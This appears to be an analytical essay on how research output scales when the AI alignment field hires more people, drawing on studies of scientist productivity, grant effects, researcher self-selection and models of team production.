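Another objection is that Q measures popularity rather than quality. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) applies the Q-model to writers, musicians and film-makers. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, points out that in those data the number of ratings a book receives barely correlates with its average rating (0.02), and that the correlation for films is only 0.15. Simkin also estimates the correlation between Q and winning a Nobel Prize at 0.19, and concludes that a high Q is closer to a gift for marketing.

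That conclusion doesn't follow from the Nobel figures. By Simkin's estimate, the sample of physicists contained about 25 laureates and 2,890 other people, and 5 of the 25 physicists with the highest Q were laureates. Laureates were therefore more than twenty times as common in the top group (20 per cent) as in the whole sample (less than 1 per cent). A correlation coefficient doesn't show this because prizes are so rare. But prize committees notice famous work, so a Nobel Prize is not a fully independent test of quality.

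### What one grant does to a career

Sociologists call the tendency of success to bring more success the "Matthew effect". Researchers measure it by comparing applicants who barely won a grant with those who barely missed it, since the two groups should be about equally able.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared applicants who narrowly won early-career grants in the Netherlands with those who narrowly missed. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that the narrow winners later accumulated more than twice as much funding as the near-misses, partly because the near-misses stopped competing. *Inequality in science funding* (2018), a news report on the study, adds that by 2018 the narrow winners were 50 per cent more likely to be professors.

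Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America and found a smaller effect. Among all applicants, 26 per cent of those who won an early grant later won another, compared with 15 per cent of those who did not. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20 and 18 per cent, a gap of about 3 points before rounding. Roughly a quarter of the 11-point gap therefore comes from the grant itself, and most of the rest comes from differences that existed before the grant. The 3-point gap is uncertain, since chance alone would produce one that large about 9 per cent of the time. Winners had an advantage mainly because they were more likely to apply again, and reviewers did not give them higher scores.

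More money also didn't clearly lead to better work. Traag and colleagues found that narrow winners and near-misses had similar citation rates after the first decision. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, found that an early grant increased later research income but had no other overall effect on academic output, although women who won gained citations. *Early-career setback and future career impact* reports that American near-misses later outperformed narrow winners, despite receiving $0.29 million less on average from the National Institutes of Health over the next five years. Traag and colleagues suspect a selection effect, because unsuccessful applicants may be especially likely to apply again if their work is well cited.

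These studies concern one grant and people near the funding line, so they can't rule out larger effects from decades of small advantages. Competition can also turn small differences in ability into large differences in position, as *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* shows for academic hiring. Suppose two groups of graduates have abilities that follow normal curves half a standard deviation apart. If universities hire only people at least three standard deviations above the weaker group's average, the stronger group gets 4.6 times as many jobs per graduate.

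The rules of the competition for funding also affect inequality. American grant totals follow a lognormal distribution, which Zhukov and colleagues take as a sign that advantage does not grow unchecked, since they associate unchecked growth with a power law. They also find that the most successful people stand out less when funding temporarily doubles or becomes less selective.

### Students, co-authors and universities

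Resources have a larger measured effect than single grants. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022) combined publication records with job and survey data for 78,802 professors at 262 American universities. Professors at the most prestigious universities published about twice as many papers as those at the least prestigious. Zhang and colleagues divided each professor's papers into those written with and without students and postdocs from the professor's group.

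Professors averaged 1.92 papers a year in the 12 disciplines where they normally publish with a research group, and 1.05 in the 13 where they don't. Excluding papers written with their groups, the averages were nearly the same, at 0.74 and 0.78. Students and postdocs at prestigious universities were hardly more productive than those elsewhere, but there were more of them. In the group-based disciplines, the most prestigious tenth of institutions had on average 4.2 times as many funded junior researchers per professor as the least prestigious tenth.

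Zhang and colleagues also compared professors who changed universities mid-career. Those who moved somewhere with more funded junior researchers later had groups with 0.9 more members than similar professors who moved somewhere with fewer. This is evidence that the environment affects group size, although it doesn't directly measure the effect on papers.

They conclude that labour, not inherent skill, largely explains the advantage of elite universities, but their own figures leave more room for other causes. Each step up their ten-level prestige scale adds 0.06 group papers a year and 0.04 papers written without the group, so group papers account for about 60 per cent of the rise. Good researchers may also attract students and the money to pay them, in which case ability causes some of the labour advantage.

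Differences between universities also account for only a small part of the inequality between people. If average output rises steadily across the ten levels of prestige, doubling from the lowest to the highest, the differences between levels produce a variance of about 0.05 in the logarithm of output. The same variance was about 0.5 for the paper counts of the continuous publishers studied by Ioannidis and colleagues, so on this rough comparison prestige explains a tenth of the inequality. Labour as a whole explains more, because group size also varies within departments.

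Researchers disagree about whether elite universities make academics more productive or select those who already are. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, compared matched pairs of academics in one field and concluded that where academics work drives their productivity, and that selection doesn't. Garro-Marín, Kahn and Lang, in *Do Elite Universities Overpay Their Faculty?*, find that elite universities pay more because they hire the most valued academics. Academics in their data are as likely to move to a less prestigious university as to a more prestigious one, and their pay rises either way. *The European research elite* (2025) finds that, in 11 countries, institutional characteristics only weakly predict who becomes a top producer, and suggests that some people have an inner drive that persists in any setting.

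*Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Foreign-trained professors in the United States publish more papers than their colleagues, including more in the most-cited 1 per cent. Comparing people of the same rank in the same field, institution and year shrinks their lead in top papers by 96 per cent, but their lead in total papers by only 22 per cent. Citation impact is therefore closely tied to where people work. But universities choose whom to hire, so comparing people within one university also removes any differences in ability that affected where they were hired.

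Co-authors are another resource. *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much each person contributes to joint papers, using the first and last authors of 20 million articles. It assumes that a pair's rate of publication is the sum of two personal rates, and that a joint paper's chance of being highly cited is the sum of two personal chances. The model gives a high rate to a scientist who publishes a lot with every co-author, but if the scientist publishes a lot only with one very productive partner, it attributes most of their joint output to the partner.

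Among 198,202 mid-career researchers, the personal publication rates were much less unequal than the raw counts. They averaged 0.39 papers a year with a standard deviation of 0.15, and Li and colleagues describe the distribution as normal. If it were, the top tenth would write about 17 per cent of the papers, compared with the 28 per cent estimated above for the continuous publishers. But the distribution can't be normal at the extreme, because about 40 people had a rate above 2 and a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would have none.

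Researchers' personal chances of producing a highly cited paper were still very unequal. They averaged 4 per cent with a standard deviation of 8 points, and for 59 per cent of researchers the estimate was practically zero. Some of this inequality must be luck. About 8 per cent of papers in these data are highly cited, and at that rate someone with ten papers has a 43 per cent chance of having none that are highly cited. But luck can't explain all of it, because researchers with high estimates were more likely to have high estimates ten years later than luck alone would predict.

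### Who stays in research

People who leave research early also affect the measurements. Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023), in *Publish or Perish*, studied 5.6 million biomedical papers from 1980 to 2009. In a simple comparison by experience, citations per paper rise and then fall over the career. When Yu and colleagues compared each author only with the same author at other ages, citations per paper fell throughout the career. Papers whose first authors were at the start of their careers received 19 more citations than those with the most experienced first authors, or 65 per cent of the average. For last authors, who usually run the laboratory, the difference was 14 citations, or 48 per cent.

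The simple comparison hides this decline because more able researchers stay longer. Those who remain after 20 years are better on average than beginners, even though each is past the age when their own papers do best. However, Yu and colleagues found that the quality of a researcher's best work changes little over their career, which fits the random-impact rule better than the falling average does.

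Because of attrition, samples of established scientists understate how much ability varies among people who enter a field. The 2,887 physicists came from a database of 236,884, and all of them had careers of at least 20 years. A young field like alignment probably has a wider range of ability, since it includes people who will soon leave. Attrition also makes career totals more unequal than annual output, because more able people also work for more years.

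### What anyone could know beforehand

A lottery has very unequal results, but before the draw all the tickets are worth the same. Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd applied this distinction to job performance in an informal 2021 review, which Todd summarises in 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*. The inequality visible afterwards includes luck, so the part that matters for hiring is the inequality that someone could have predicted. Daniel and Todd guess that predictable output is still heavy-tailed in some fields, but less so than past output.

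They think the evidence that early performance predicts later output is clearest in science. Scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict how much people later publish. Early-career performance also predicts lifetime publications, even after accounting for luck. Olympiad scores are especially useful because contestants earn them before they have students, grants or a scientific reputation. But the scores don't separate ability from the advantages that follow from it, since a high score can also get someone into a better university.

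When Daniel and Todd posted the review on a forum, commenters objected to their use of "heavy-tailed". Mathematicians call every lognormal distribution heavy-tailed, but one with a small spread is almost indistinguishable from a normal distribution. The top 1 per cent of people produce only 2.2 per cent of the total if the variance of the logarithm is 0.1, and 9 per cent if it is 1. Todd had suggested that multiplying two normally distributed abilities is enough to produce heavy tails. One commenter simulated this with two abilities spread like IQ scores and found that the top 1 per cent produced 1.6 per cent of the total. The commenter recommended asking what share the top performers produce instead of whether a distribution is heavy-tailed, which is also the more useful question for an effort model.

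Other commenters argued that citations and book sales measure success rather than output. Researchers tend to cite the best-known paper on a subject even if another is nearly as good, so a small difference in quality can become a large difference in citations. Daniel replied that people who want to improve the world care about effects, whatever produces them. That defence is fair when the effects are real, but a citation copied from another bibliography has no effect on the world.

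The summary claims that moving from the 80th percentile of a field to the 90th or 95th could mean several times the expected output. That requires a lot of predictable inequality. In a lognormal distribution with σ = 1, which fits the citations of the continuous publishers, the 90th percentile is 1.6 times the 80th, and the 95th is 2.2 times the 80th. The expected gains are smaller if only part of the inequality is predictable.

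The Q-model gives a rough idea of how quickly a researcher's record becomes informative. In an illustrative calculation, Q accounts for 18 per cent of the variance in average log impact when a researcher has one paper, 53 per cent with five papers and 82 per cent with twenty. These figures are optimistic for hiring, because they use citations over ten years, which recent graduates don't have yet.

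Poor prediction is a serious problem for an employer choosing between two applicants. It matters less for estimating a field's total effort, because able people contribute just as much even if nobody identified them in advance.

### A range for the personal share

A modeller could reasonably attribute between a quarter and two thirds of the measured inequality (the variance of the logarithm of output) to the researchers themselves. This range is a judgement based on the evidence above, and no study has measured the share.

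The lower figure comes from counting only Q as personal and attributing all differences in the number of papers to students, co-authors and time. Q accounts for 27 per cent of the variance in career citations. The publication rates that Li and colleagues estimated give a similar figure for papers, about 28 per cent of the variance among continuous publishers.

The upper figure comes from counting all of Q, its link with the number of papers, and half of the remaining variance in the number of papers. These add up to 72 per cent, or about two thirds after a small deduction for the effect of institutions and reputation on Q. A much higher estimate would ignore the large share of papers that professors write with their groups. It would be hard to reconcile an estimate much below a quarter with the stability of Q, or with the fact that Olympiad scores predict later publications.

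The table applies these shares to a lognormal with σ = 1.

| Share of variance assigned to persons | 99th percentile relative to the median | Output of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.2 times | 22% |
| 40% | 4.4 times | 26% |
| 67% | 6.7 times | 32% |
| 100% (citations as measured) | 10 times | 39% |

At the bottom of the range, removing three quarters of the variance only halves σ, so the top tenth still produce more than twice as much per person as the average researcher. For people moving into alignment from other fields, a figure around 40 per cent seems a better default than one near the top of the range, because some of what makes a physicist productive is knowledge of physics. The fact that Q stays constant within physics is no evidence that it would stay constant after a move.

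## Whether logarithmic returns hold for typical and marginal hires

Returns can stay logarithmic even if researchers differ very widely in productivity and average quality falls somewhat as a field grows. If the best people join first, each doubling of headcount adds less than it would if quality stayed constant, but in the simplest version of this assumption, each doubling still adds the same amount as the one before.

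These results assume that contributions add up, so that two researchers, each half as productive as a colleague, together achieve as much as that colleague does.

### A constant factor drops out

If a field has accumulated N researcher-years of average quality c, the chance of success in Cotton-Barratt's box model depends on

ln(cN) = ln c + ln N.

The factor c affects how likely the field is to have succeeded by now, but not the value of a further doubling. In the illustrative box, which runs from 100 units of effort to a million, a further doubling is worth 7.5 percentage points.

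The value of a single hire does depend on quality. Let z be the quality-weighted stock, and let q be the newcomer's productivity relative to the reference researcher. One more unit of effort raises the chance of success by 1/(zw), where w is the width of the box. The newcomer adds q units in a year, so a year of their work raises it by q/(zw). For any fixed q, this gain is still inversely proportional to the stock. A hire half as productive as another is worth half as much at every size of field.

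If the average researcher is the reference, q for a typical hire is the median divided by the mean. *Does EA have a model for scientific impact*, a post on an effective altruism forum, makes the same adjustment. In a field of N people, the average worker contributes 1/N of the total and the typical worker contributes (median/mean)/N. For a lognormal distribution, the ratio of median to mean is e^(−σ²/2), which is 0.61 when σ = 1 and 0.32 when σ = 1.5. With a stock of 1,000 units in the illustrative box, an average researcher-year adds a chance of about 1 in 9,200. A median researcher-year adds about 1 in 15,200 when σ = 1 and 1 in 28,400 when σ = 1.5.

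If only a quarter to two thirds of the variance at σ = 1 is personal, the ratio is between 0.88 and 0.72. Treating a typical hire as an average one then overstates the benefit by 13 to 40 per cent. This error is modest compared with the uncertainty about w, since the commenter's proposed gain of 5 to 10 per cent per doubling already spans a factor of two.

The commenter objected to Taylor's original estimate on the grounds that a newcomer adds less than the average. That objection would apply even if everyone were equally able. In the illustrative box, the first 1,000 units produce a 25 per cent chance of success, an average of 0.025 percentage points per unit, while the next unit adds 0.011 points, which is 43 per cent as much. The corrections for diminishing returns and unequal ability multiply, so if σ = 1, a new researcher of median ability adds about 26 per cent as much as the average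 unit of past effort.

### Who joins next

If newcomers have the same spread of ability as existing researchers, an assumption called proportional entry, average quality stays constant as a field grows. The 2022 forum post that counted 400 people in AI safety relied on this assumption. After fitting Lotka's law to posts on the Alignment Forum, it doubled the number of authors with one post and found that total posts doubled too. It inferred that a field's output rises in proportion to its headcount, because growth adds productive and unproductive people in the same proportions as before.

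The arithmetic is right, but it assumes its conclusion. Doubling the number of one-post authors while keeping the exponent fixed doubles the number of authors at every level of output, which is what proportional entry means. Six months of posts can't show whether the next 80 authors will resemble the first 80.

The opposite extreme is best-first entry, in which the most able people join before the less able. Suppose that M people could work on alignment, that their productivity follows a Pareto distribution with minimum m and tail index α, and that the field always consists of the N most productive. The share of the pool at or above the person ranked r is r/M. Setting this equal to (m/s)^α and solving for s gives that person's productivity:

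s(r) = m (M/r)^(1/α).

Adding up everyone from rank 1 to rank N, with an integral in place of the sum, gives the field's effort per year:

effort = m M^(1/α) × N^(1 − 1/α) / (1 − 1/α).

Quality-weighted effort grows as N to the power (1 − 1/α). Dividing it by N gives the average productivity, s(N) / (1 − 1/α). The marginal hire is the person ranked N, who produces s(N), or 1 − 1/α times the average. The same number is the headcount elasticity, the percentage rise in effort from a 1 per cent rise in headcount. With α = 2, hiring 1 per cent more people adds half a per cent to the field's effort, and the marginal hire is half as productive as the average researcher.

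The logarithm of effort is then a constant plus (1 − 1/α) times the logarithm of headcount. The box model uses cumulative effort instead of annual effort, but after long steady growth the two rise at the same rate, so the same relation holds. Returns are still logarithmic in headcount, but the slope is lower. In the illustrative box, each doubling of headcount adds 5.0 points at α = 3 and 3.8 points at α = 2, compared with 7.5 under proportional entry.

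The table shows these illustrative results for several values of α. The last two columns give the factor by which headcount must grow for effort to double.

| Tail index α | Typical hire, relative to average | Marginal hire, relative to average | Headcount multiple, by formula | Headcount multiple, summing ranks from 600 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 4 | 3.9 |
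| 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 8 | 6.9 |
| 1.3 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 20 | 13 |

The formula for the headcount multiple that doubles output is 2 raised to the power 1/(1 − 1/α). It works well until α gets close to 1, when the first few ranks produce much of the total. The integral behind it starts at rank zero, where the curve goes to infinity, so at α = 1.3 it counts the top person's output 4.3 times. It puts the total for 600 people at 19.0 times the top person's output, while adding the ranks one at a time gives 15.2 times. Doubling that second total takes about 7,700 people, or 13 times as many. The formula's multiple of 20 is still correct as a ratio of averages over many randomly drawn pools, but a few pools with an extremely productive leader pull those averages up, and the multiple for a typical pool is closer to 13.

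At α = 2, effort grows with the square root of headcount. This relationship is easy to confuse with Price's law, which doesn't predict how total effort changes when a field adds researchers.

Logarithmic returns in headcount break down if α is 1 or less. At α = 1, effort grows only with the logarithm of headcount, so the chance of success grows with the logarithm of a logarithm. Below 1, even an endless supply of recruits would add only a finite amount of effort. Lotka's chemists had an index of about 0.9, but the index for the personal part of the inequality is higher. The standard deviation of the logarithm of a Pareto variable is 1/α, so keeping only the personal 40 per cent of the variance raises the index for Alignment Forum posts from the measured 1.3 to about 2.1. The row for α = 2 is therefore a better guide to alignment than the row for 1.3.

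If productivity in the pool is lognormal, marginal hires are worth even more relative to the average. When the field consists of the best 600 people in a pool of 100,000 and σ = 1, the marginal hire is worth 0.69 of the average, and doubling the effort would take 2.8 times as many people. If only 40 per cent of that variance is personal, the figures are 0.80 and 2.4. With σ = 1, the marginal hire's relative value falls from 0.69 to 0.56 as the field grows to 10,000 people, so the slope isn't constant and returns gradually bend below the logarithmic line.

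Two features of real recruitment make best-first entry more like proportional entry. The first is that the pool of people who could work in the field grows. Because productivity at a given rank r depends on M/r, average quality stays the same if the pool size M doubles whenever the number of researchers N does. Growth in the field lowers average quality only if the field takes a larger share of the pool.

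The other is imperfect selection. If selectors rank people by a signal that has a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of productivity, the marginal hire's expected output in the lognormal pool with σ = 1 is 0.84 of the average, up from 0.69 with perfect selection. Some selectors do better than guesswork. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* finds that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology economics admissions committee's rankings of applicants are "a remarkably strong predictor of long-run research success". When employers can rank applicants with some accuracy but not perfectly, entry is neither best-first nor proportional.

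### Average ability in American research since 1960

The most detailed evidence on how adding researchers affects their average ability comes from growth economics. The United States has far more researchers than it had in 1960, yet productivity grows no faster. Economists usually take this to mean that ideas are getting harder to find, but Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that a large part of the decline in output per researcher occurred because the average researcher became less able.

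They define a researcher as a college graduate in a scientific, engineering or related occupation whose main activity is research or development. They combine a survey of graduates with census data to estimate that the number of researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and that their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. College graduates rose from 10 to 37 per cent of workers over the same period, but the share of graduates who do research fell from 5.6 to 3.7 per cent.

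Their model builds on 1951 work by the economist A. D. Roy, in which people sort themselves into the occupations that suit them best. Each person has a general ability that is useful only with a degree, an ability specific to research, and an ability specific to other graduate jobs. People go to college if the expected gain exceeds the cost. Graduates then choose research if it offers them more than other work, counting enjoyment as well as pay. Expanding the research workforce lowers its average ability if the people at the margin, who would choose differently if conditions changed slightly, are less able than the average researcher.

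Nobody can observe these abilities directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer them from earnings. When a growing group keeps its strong members and takes in weaker ones, pay within the group becomes more unequal. Between 1960 and 2017 the variance of log earnings rose by 0.21 among researchers and by 0.24 among other graduates. In their model, all of this rise comes from selection.

A rise in inequality can't show by itself which way people sort between research and other graduate jobs. To find out, Ekerdt and Wu take graduates who answered the survey more than once between 2010 and 2015, and compare the pay of those who switched between research and other work with the pay of those who stayed. People who switch are probably near the margin, so they can stand in for the marginal members of each group. Researchers who later left research earned about 8 per cent less than those who stayed. Graduates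 in other jobs who later moved into research earned about 20 per cent more than those who did not. The marginal researcher therefore appears to be weaker than the average researcher, but stronger than the average graduate outside research.

Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 48.9 per cent between 1960 and 2017, so while the number of researchers grew sixfold, their combined ability only about tripled. This changes the estimate of how much harder ideas have become to find. Growth models describe the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries with an exponent, which is negative if past discoveries make the next ones harder. With annual productivity growth of 1.5 per cent, allowing for the fall in ability raises the exponent from −0.72 to 0.07 and makes the predicted long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high. Someone who measures alignment effort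 only by headcount can likewise blame the difficulty of the problem for a slowdown that comes from weaker recruits.

The paper is now forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, with slightly different numbers. Ekerdt and Wu (2026) extend the data to 2021 and put the fall at 52.6 per cent, or 52.5 per cent after adjusting earnings for gender and race. The spread of pay has also widened among researchers aged 35 or under, so the ageing of the workforce doesn't explain it.

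The revised version also includes evidence that doesn't depend on pay. In two national samples of young Americans, first surveyed in 1979 and 1997, the scientists and engineers in the later sample had lower and more widely spread scores on a military aptitude test, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Similarly, inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43 per cent fewer citations per year of patents than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of the patent. Allowing also for technology and the number of co-inventors hardly changes this. But Ekerdt and Wu warn that patents can't separate ability from experience, and newer inventors may need longer to master a larger body of knowledge. The test scores are more persuasive because people took the test when they were young.

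The weakest assumption is that selection caused all of the increase in the spread of pay. Wages in the United States have also become more unequal for other reasons, and if some of those affected graduates, the fall in ability was smaller than estimated. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge this, but note that other influences could also have narrowed the spread. They have some outside support, since graduates in their 2024 model are 1.9 standard deviations above non-graduates in general ability, and another study they cite finds a gap of about two in cognitive ability.

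### What this implies for a field that recruits graduates

Taken at face value, the American figures imply very poor returns to expansion. Researchers' share of the labour force rose about 2.3-fold while their average ability halved, so total research ability per member of the labour force rose by less than a fifth. This corresponds to a headcount elasticity of about 0.2, worse than any row of the table above.

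That number would be the wrong one for alignment. Ekerdt and Wu trace almost all of the fall in researchers' average ability to the expansion of college education, which brought people of lower general ability into all kinds of graduate work. Sorting among graduates slightly raised researchers' average ability, because a shrinking share of graduates went into research. Alignment recruits mainly from people who already have degrees, so the relevant comparison is between graduates who do research and other graduates who could do it.

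Selection at that margin is much weaker. As an illustration, the model's formula with the 2024 estimates implies that doubling the share of graduates who do research, from 3.65 to 7.3 per cent, would lower average research ability by about 5 per cent. The headcount elasticity is then 0.93, which is close to proportional entry.

This figure is probably too high, because pay varies much less than research output. If Shockley's rough figures for both are right, and pay rises with output, differences in log output are three to six times those in log pay. Doubling the share of graduates in research would then lower average output by 15 to 25 per cent, giving an elasticity of 0.6 to 0.75.

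In 2002 the Danish government expanded PhD enrolment, which is closer to what a funder does when it pays for extra places. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2020) compared the IQ scores of people who enrolled before and after. Ekerdt and Wu report that the expansion coincided with a substantial drop in the average IQ of PhD students. This supports positive selection among people who are already well educated, without relying on inferences from pay. It doesn't show how much research the extra students produced, since IQ is only one of many things that affect output.

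Akcigit and colleagues conclude that research subsidies achieve less than standard models predict, and that education subsidies can make them more effective. In the formula for best-first entry, a research subsidy raises N and an education subsidy raises M. A funder of alignment research faces a similar choice between paying for more research jobs and paying to train more people who could fill them.

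Based on the calculations above, a headcount elasticity between 0.6 and 0.9 seems a reasonable default for alignment, though nobody has measured it. In that range, doubling the field's effort takes between 2.2 and 3.2 times as many people.

### Early researchers may not have been the most able

The best-first assumption could be false for alignment. For years the field was obscure, and people joined because they worried about advanced AI or knew others who did. If interest rather than ability determined who joined, many of the most able candidates would still be outside the field, and later recruits could be better than the founders.

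The elasticity depends on how interest and ability are related. If they are unrelated, the early researchers were a random sample of the people who could do the work. Another random sample would be just as good on average, which is proportional entry and gives an elasticity of 1. The elasticity exceeds 1 only if newcomers are more productive on average than existing researchers. For example, if the next 400 recruits were on average 50 per cent more productive than the first 400, doubling headcount would multiply annual effort by 2.5.

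Greater competition for places gives some reason to expect an improvement. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs people early in their careers with alignment mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. The programme's admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. If the additional applicants were as able as the earlier ones, and productivity followed a Pareto distribution with α = 2, a twentyfold larger pool would make the person at any given rank about 4.5 times as productive, or 2.7 times with α = 3. Both figures are probably far too high, because some people apply more than once and a popular programme also attracts people who are less suited to it.

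The early researchers may also have been better than their credentials suggest. The first of Shockley's hurdles is thinking of a good problem, and people who took alignment seriously before it was respectable may have been unusually good at that. A larger and more competitive intake could have higher test scores and still be worse at thinking of good problems.

Any improvement from widening the pool lasts only until the field has recruited the strongest people from outside. After that, further growth means hiring lower-ranked people again. An elasticity above 1 could last for a doubling or two and then fall below 1. Extrapolating from a period when the field was becoming fashionable would then overestimate the gains from later growth.

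Fast growth has a separate effect on average quality because it raises the share of recent recruits. Yu and colleagues found that less able researchers tend to leave early, so recent recruits are less able on average than their older colleagues. Under steady growth, the share of recent recruits stays constant, and the effect is another constant factor that drops out. But if growth speeds up, average quality falls for a while even when each intake is as good as the one before.

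Comparing successive intakes at the same career stage would help to settle this. The comparison would need a measure of research quality that doesn't reward early researchers for having named the main ideas first. Until someone does this, the direction of change in alignment remains uncertain, and an elasticity of 1 is a defensible assumption for the near future.

### What newcomers should expect to contribute

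People deciding whether to join usually don't know where they would rank. Taylor advises people in that position to expect to contribute the mean. This sounds too generous, because most people are below the mean when output is unequal. If output is lognormally distributed, 69 per cent of people are below the mean when σ = 1, and 77 per cent when σ = 1.5.

Using the mean is still right for someone who really is a random draw. If 100 such people join, their expected combined contribution is 100 times the mean, because the few exceptional ones make up for the many who fall short. Logarithmic returns don't change this. One person's work is so small relative to the total stock of effort that the curve is almost straight over that distance, so the expected benefit depends only on the expected value of q. A funder who supports a large group of unknown researchers should also use the mean, even though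 a typical member will produce less.

The difficulty is which mean to use. Under proportional entry, newcomers can use the mean of the existing field, and Taylor's answer is exactly right. Under best-first entry, when the field doubles, the new half contributes only 41 per cent as much effort as the old half if α = 2, and 59 per cent if α = 3. Newcomers with no information about their own ability still know that they didn't join earlier, and how much this should lower their estimate depends on how the field recruits.

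Most applicants also have some information about their own expected output. An offer from a selective programme is evidence that it is high, and a series of rejections is evidence that it is low. The better selectors are at judging applicants, the further each decision should move the estimate of an applicant's output from the mean.

The answer also depends on whether the number of places is fixed. If it is, a person who accepts a job takes it from the next candidate and adds only the difference between their outputs. Suppose a newcomer would produce 1.5 times the field's average and the next candidate would produce half the average. The newcomer then adds as much as one average researcher produces, or more if the next candidate finds another way to do their work. Someone who only just gets in adds almost nothing by accepting, because the runner-up is nearly as good. But a funder who pays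 for an additional place gains the marginal hire's whole output.

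## Whether several ordinary researchers can replace an outstanding one

If contributions add up, as the calculations of best-first entry assume, ten researchers can replace one who is ten times as productive. This is roughly true for some research, since ten people can run ten times as many routine tests as one. But ten ordinary researchers may not have the idea that an outstanding one would have had. And in a long proof or a complicated engineering project, one person's mistake can spoil everyone else's work.

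### Two teams with the same total

In a hypothetical uneven team of ten, one member has a productivity of 10 and the other nine have 1 each. In a hypothetical even team of ten, the members have 1.9 each. Both teams total 19, so a model based on quality-weighted effort treats them as equal.

Adding up is only one possible rule. If ten people work separately on the same puzzle and only the best solution matters, the team does as well as its best member. If each person makes one part of a machine that works only as well as its worst part, the team does as well as its weakest member. Economists often use a formula that covers everything in between, the constant-elasticity mix:

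output = ((a₁^ρ + a₂^ρ + … + aₙ^ρ) / n)^(1/ρ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the members' productivities, and a higher ρ gives more weight to the stronger members. At ρ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, which weights all members equally. At ρ = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which a few low values pull down sharply.

| Rule | Uneven team | Even team | Better team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 19 | 19 | neither |
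| Mix with ρ = 2 | 3.3 | 1.9 | uneven |
| Mix with ρ = −1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | even |
| Best member | 10 | 1.9 | uneven |
| Weakest member | 1 | 1.9 | even |

If another ordinary researcher replaces the uneven team's outstanding member, output falls by 47 per cent under the sum rule, by 90 per cent under the best-member rule, and not at all under the weakest-member rule.

The best-known weakest-link model comes from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993), named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A product requires n tasks, and a worker's skill q is the share of the product's maximum value that survives that worker's task, on average. Leaving aside capital, expected output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together, so it depends on every member and not only on the worst. Each q lies between 0 and 1, so the productivities of the two invented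 teams must first be divided by some maximum. Whatever the maximum, the even team's output is 61 times the uneven team's (1.9^10 / 10).

Small differences in skill compound in this model. Ten workers with a q of 0.95 preserve 60 per cent of the product's value, while ten with a q of 0.99 preserve 90 per cent. Replacing one of the 0.95 workers with a perfect one raises the figure only from 60 to 63 per cent. Kremer assumes that two mediocre workers can't do the job of one good one within a single chain of tasks, although a firm can set up as many separate chains as it likes.

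Under both the O-ring and best-member rules, it is hard to replace outstanding people with a larger number of ordinary ones, but the rules have opposite implications for where outstanding people should work. Under the O-ring rule, they should work together. Suppose four workers have skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and each product needs two workers. Pairing workers of equal skill gives outputs of 0.81 and 0.25, or 1.06 in total, while two mixed pairs give 0.45 each, or 0.90 in total. Under the best-member rule, outstanding people should spread out, because a second one adds nothing to a team that already has one.

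### The best of many attempts

Many kinds of research resemble a search, in which people make many attempts and most of the value comes from the best one. How fast the best result improves with more attempts depends on how the value of attempts is distributed.

Suppose first that it follows an exponential distribution with mean μ, and rank N attempts from worst to best. The worst has an expected value of μ/N. Exponential distributions have no memory: however high a level a value has already passed, its expected excess over that level is still μ. The expected gap between the worst attempt and the next is therefore μ/(N − 1), the following gap is μ/(N − 2), and so on up to a final gap of μ. Adding the gaps gives

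expected best = μ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ μ (ln N + 0.58).

Each doubling of the number of attempts adds about 0.69μ, whatever N is, and the Nth attempt adds μ/N. Cotton-Barratt's box model has the same logarithmic returns, including the 1/z factor, but there they arise because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Here people may know the distribution of attempts exactly, and returns are logarithmic because a new attempt seldom beats the best earlier one. So evidence that a field has had logarithmic returns would not show that the box model is right.

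If attempts follow a Pareto distribution with minimum m and tail index α, the expected number above a level s is N(m/s)^α. The best attempt usually lies near the level where this number equals one, which is

s = m N^(1/α).

The expected best result grows at the same rate when α is above 1. At α = 2, each doubling of attempts multiplies the best result by 1.41, so each doubling adds more than the one before. A forum commenter who simulated draws from a heavy-tailed distribution found that the best draw grew roughly in proportion to the number of draws, as the formula gives for an α close to 1.

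The table shows the median value of the best attempt, as a multiple of the median single attempt.

| Attempts | Exponential | Lognormal, σ = 1 | Pareto, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 12 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 24 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 45 | 85 |

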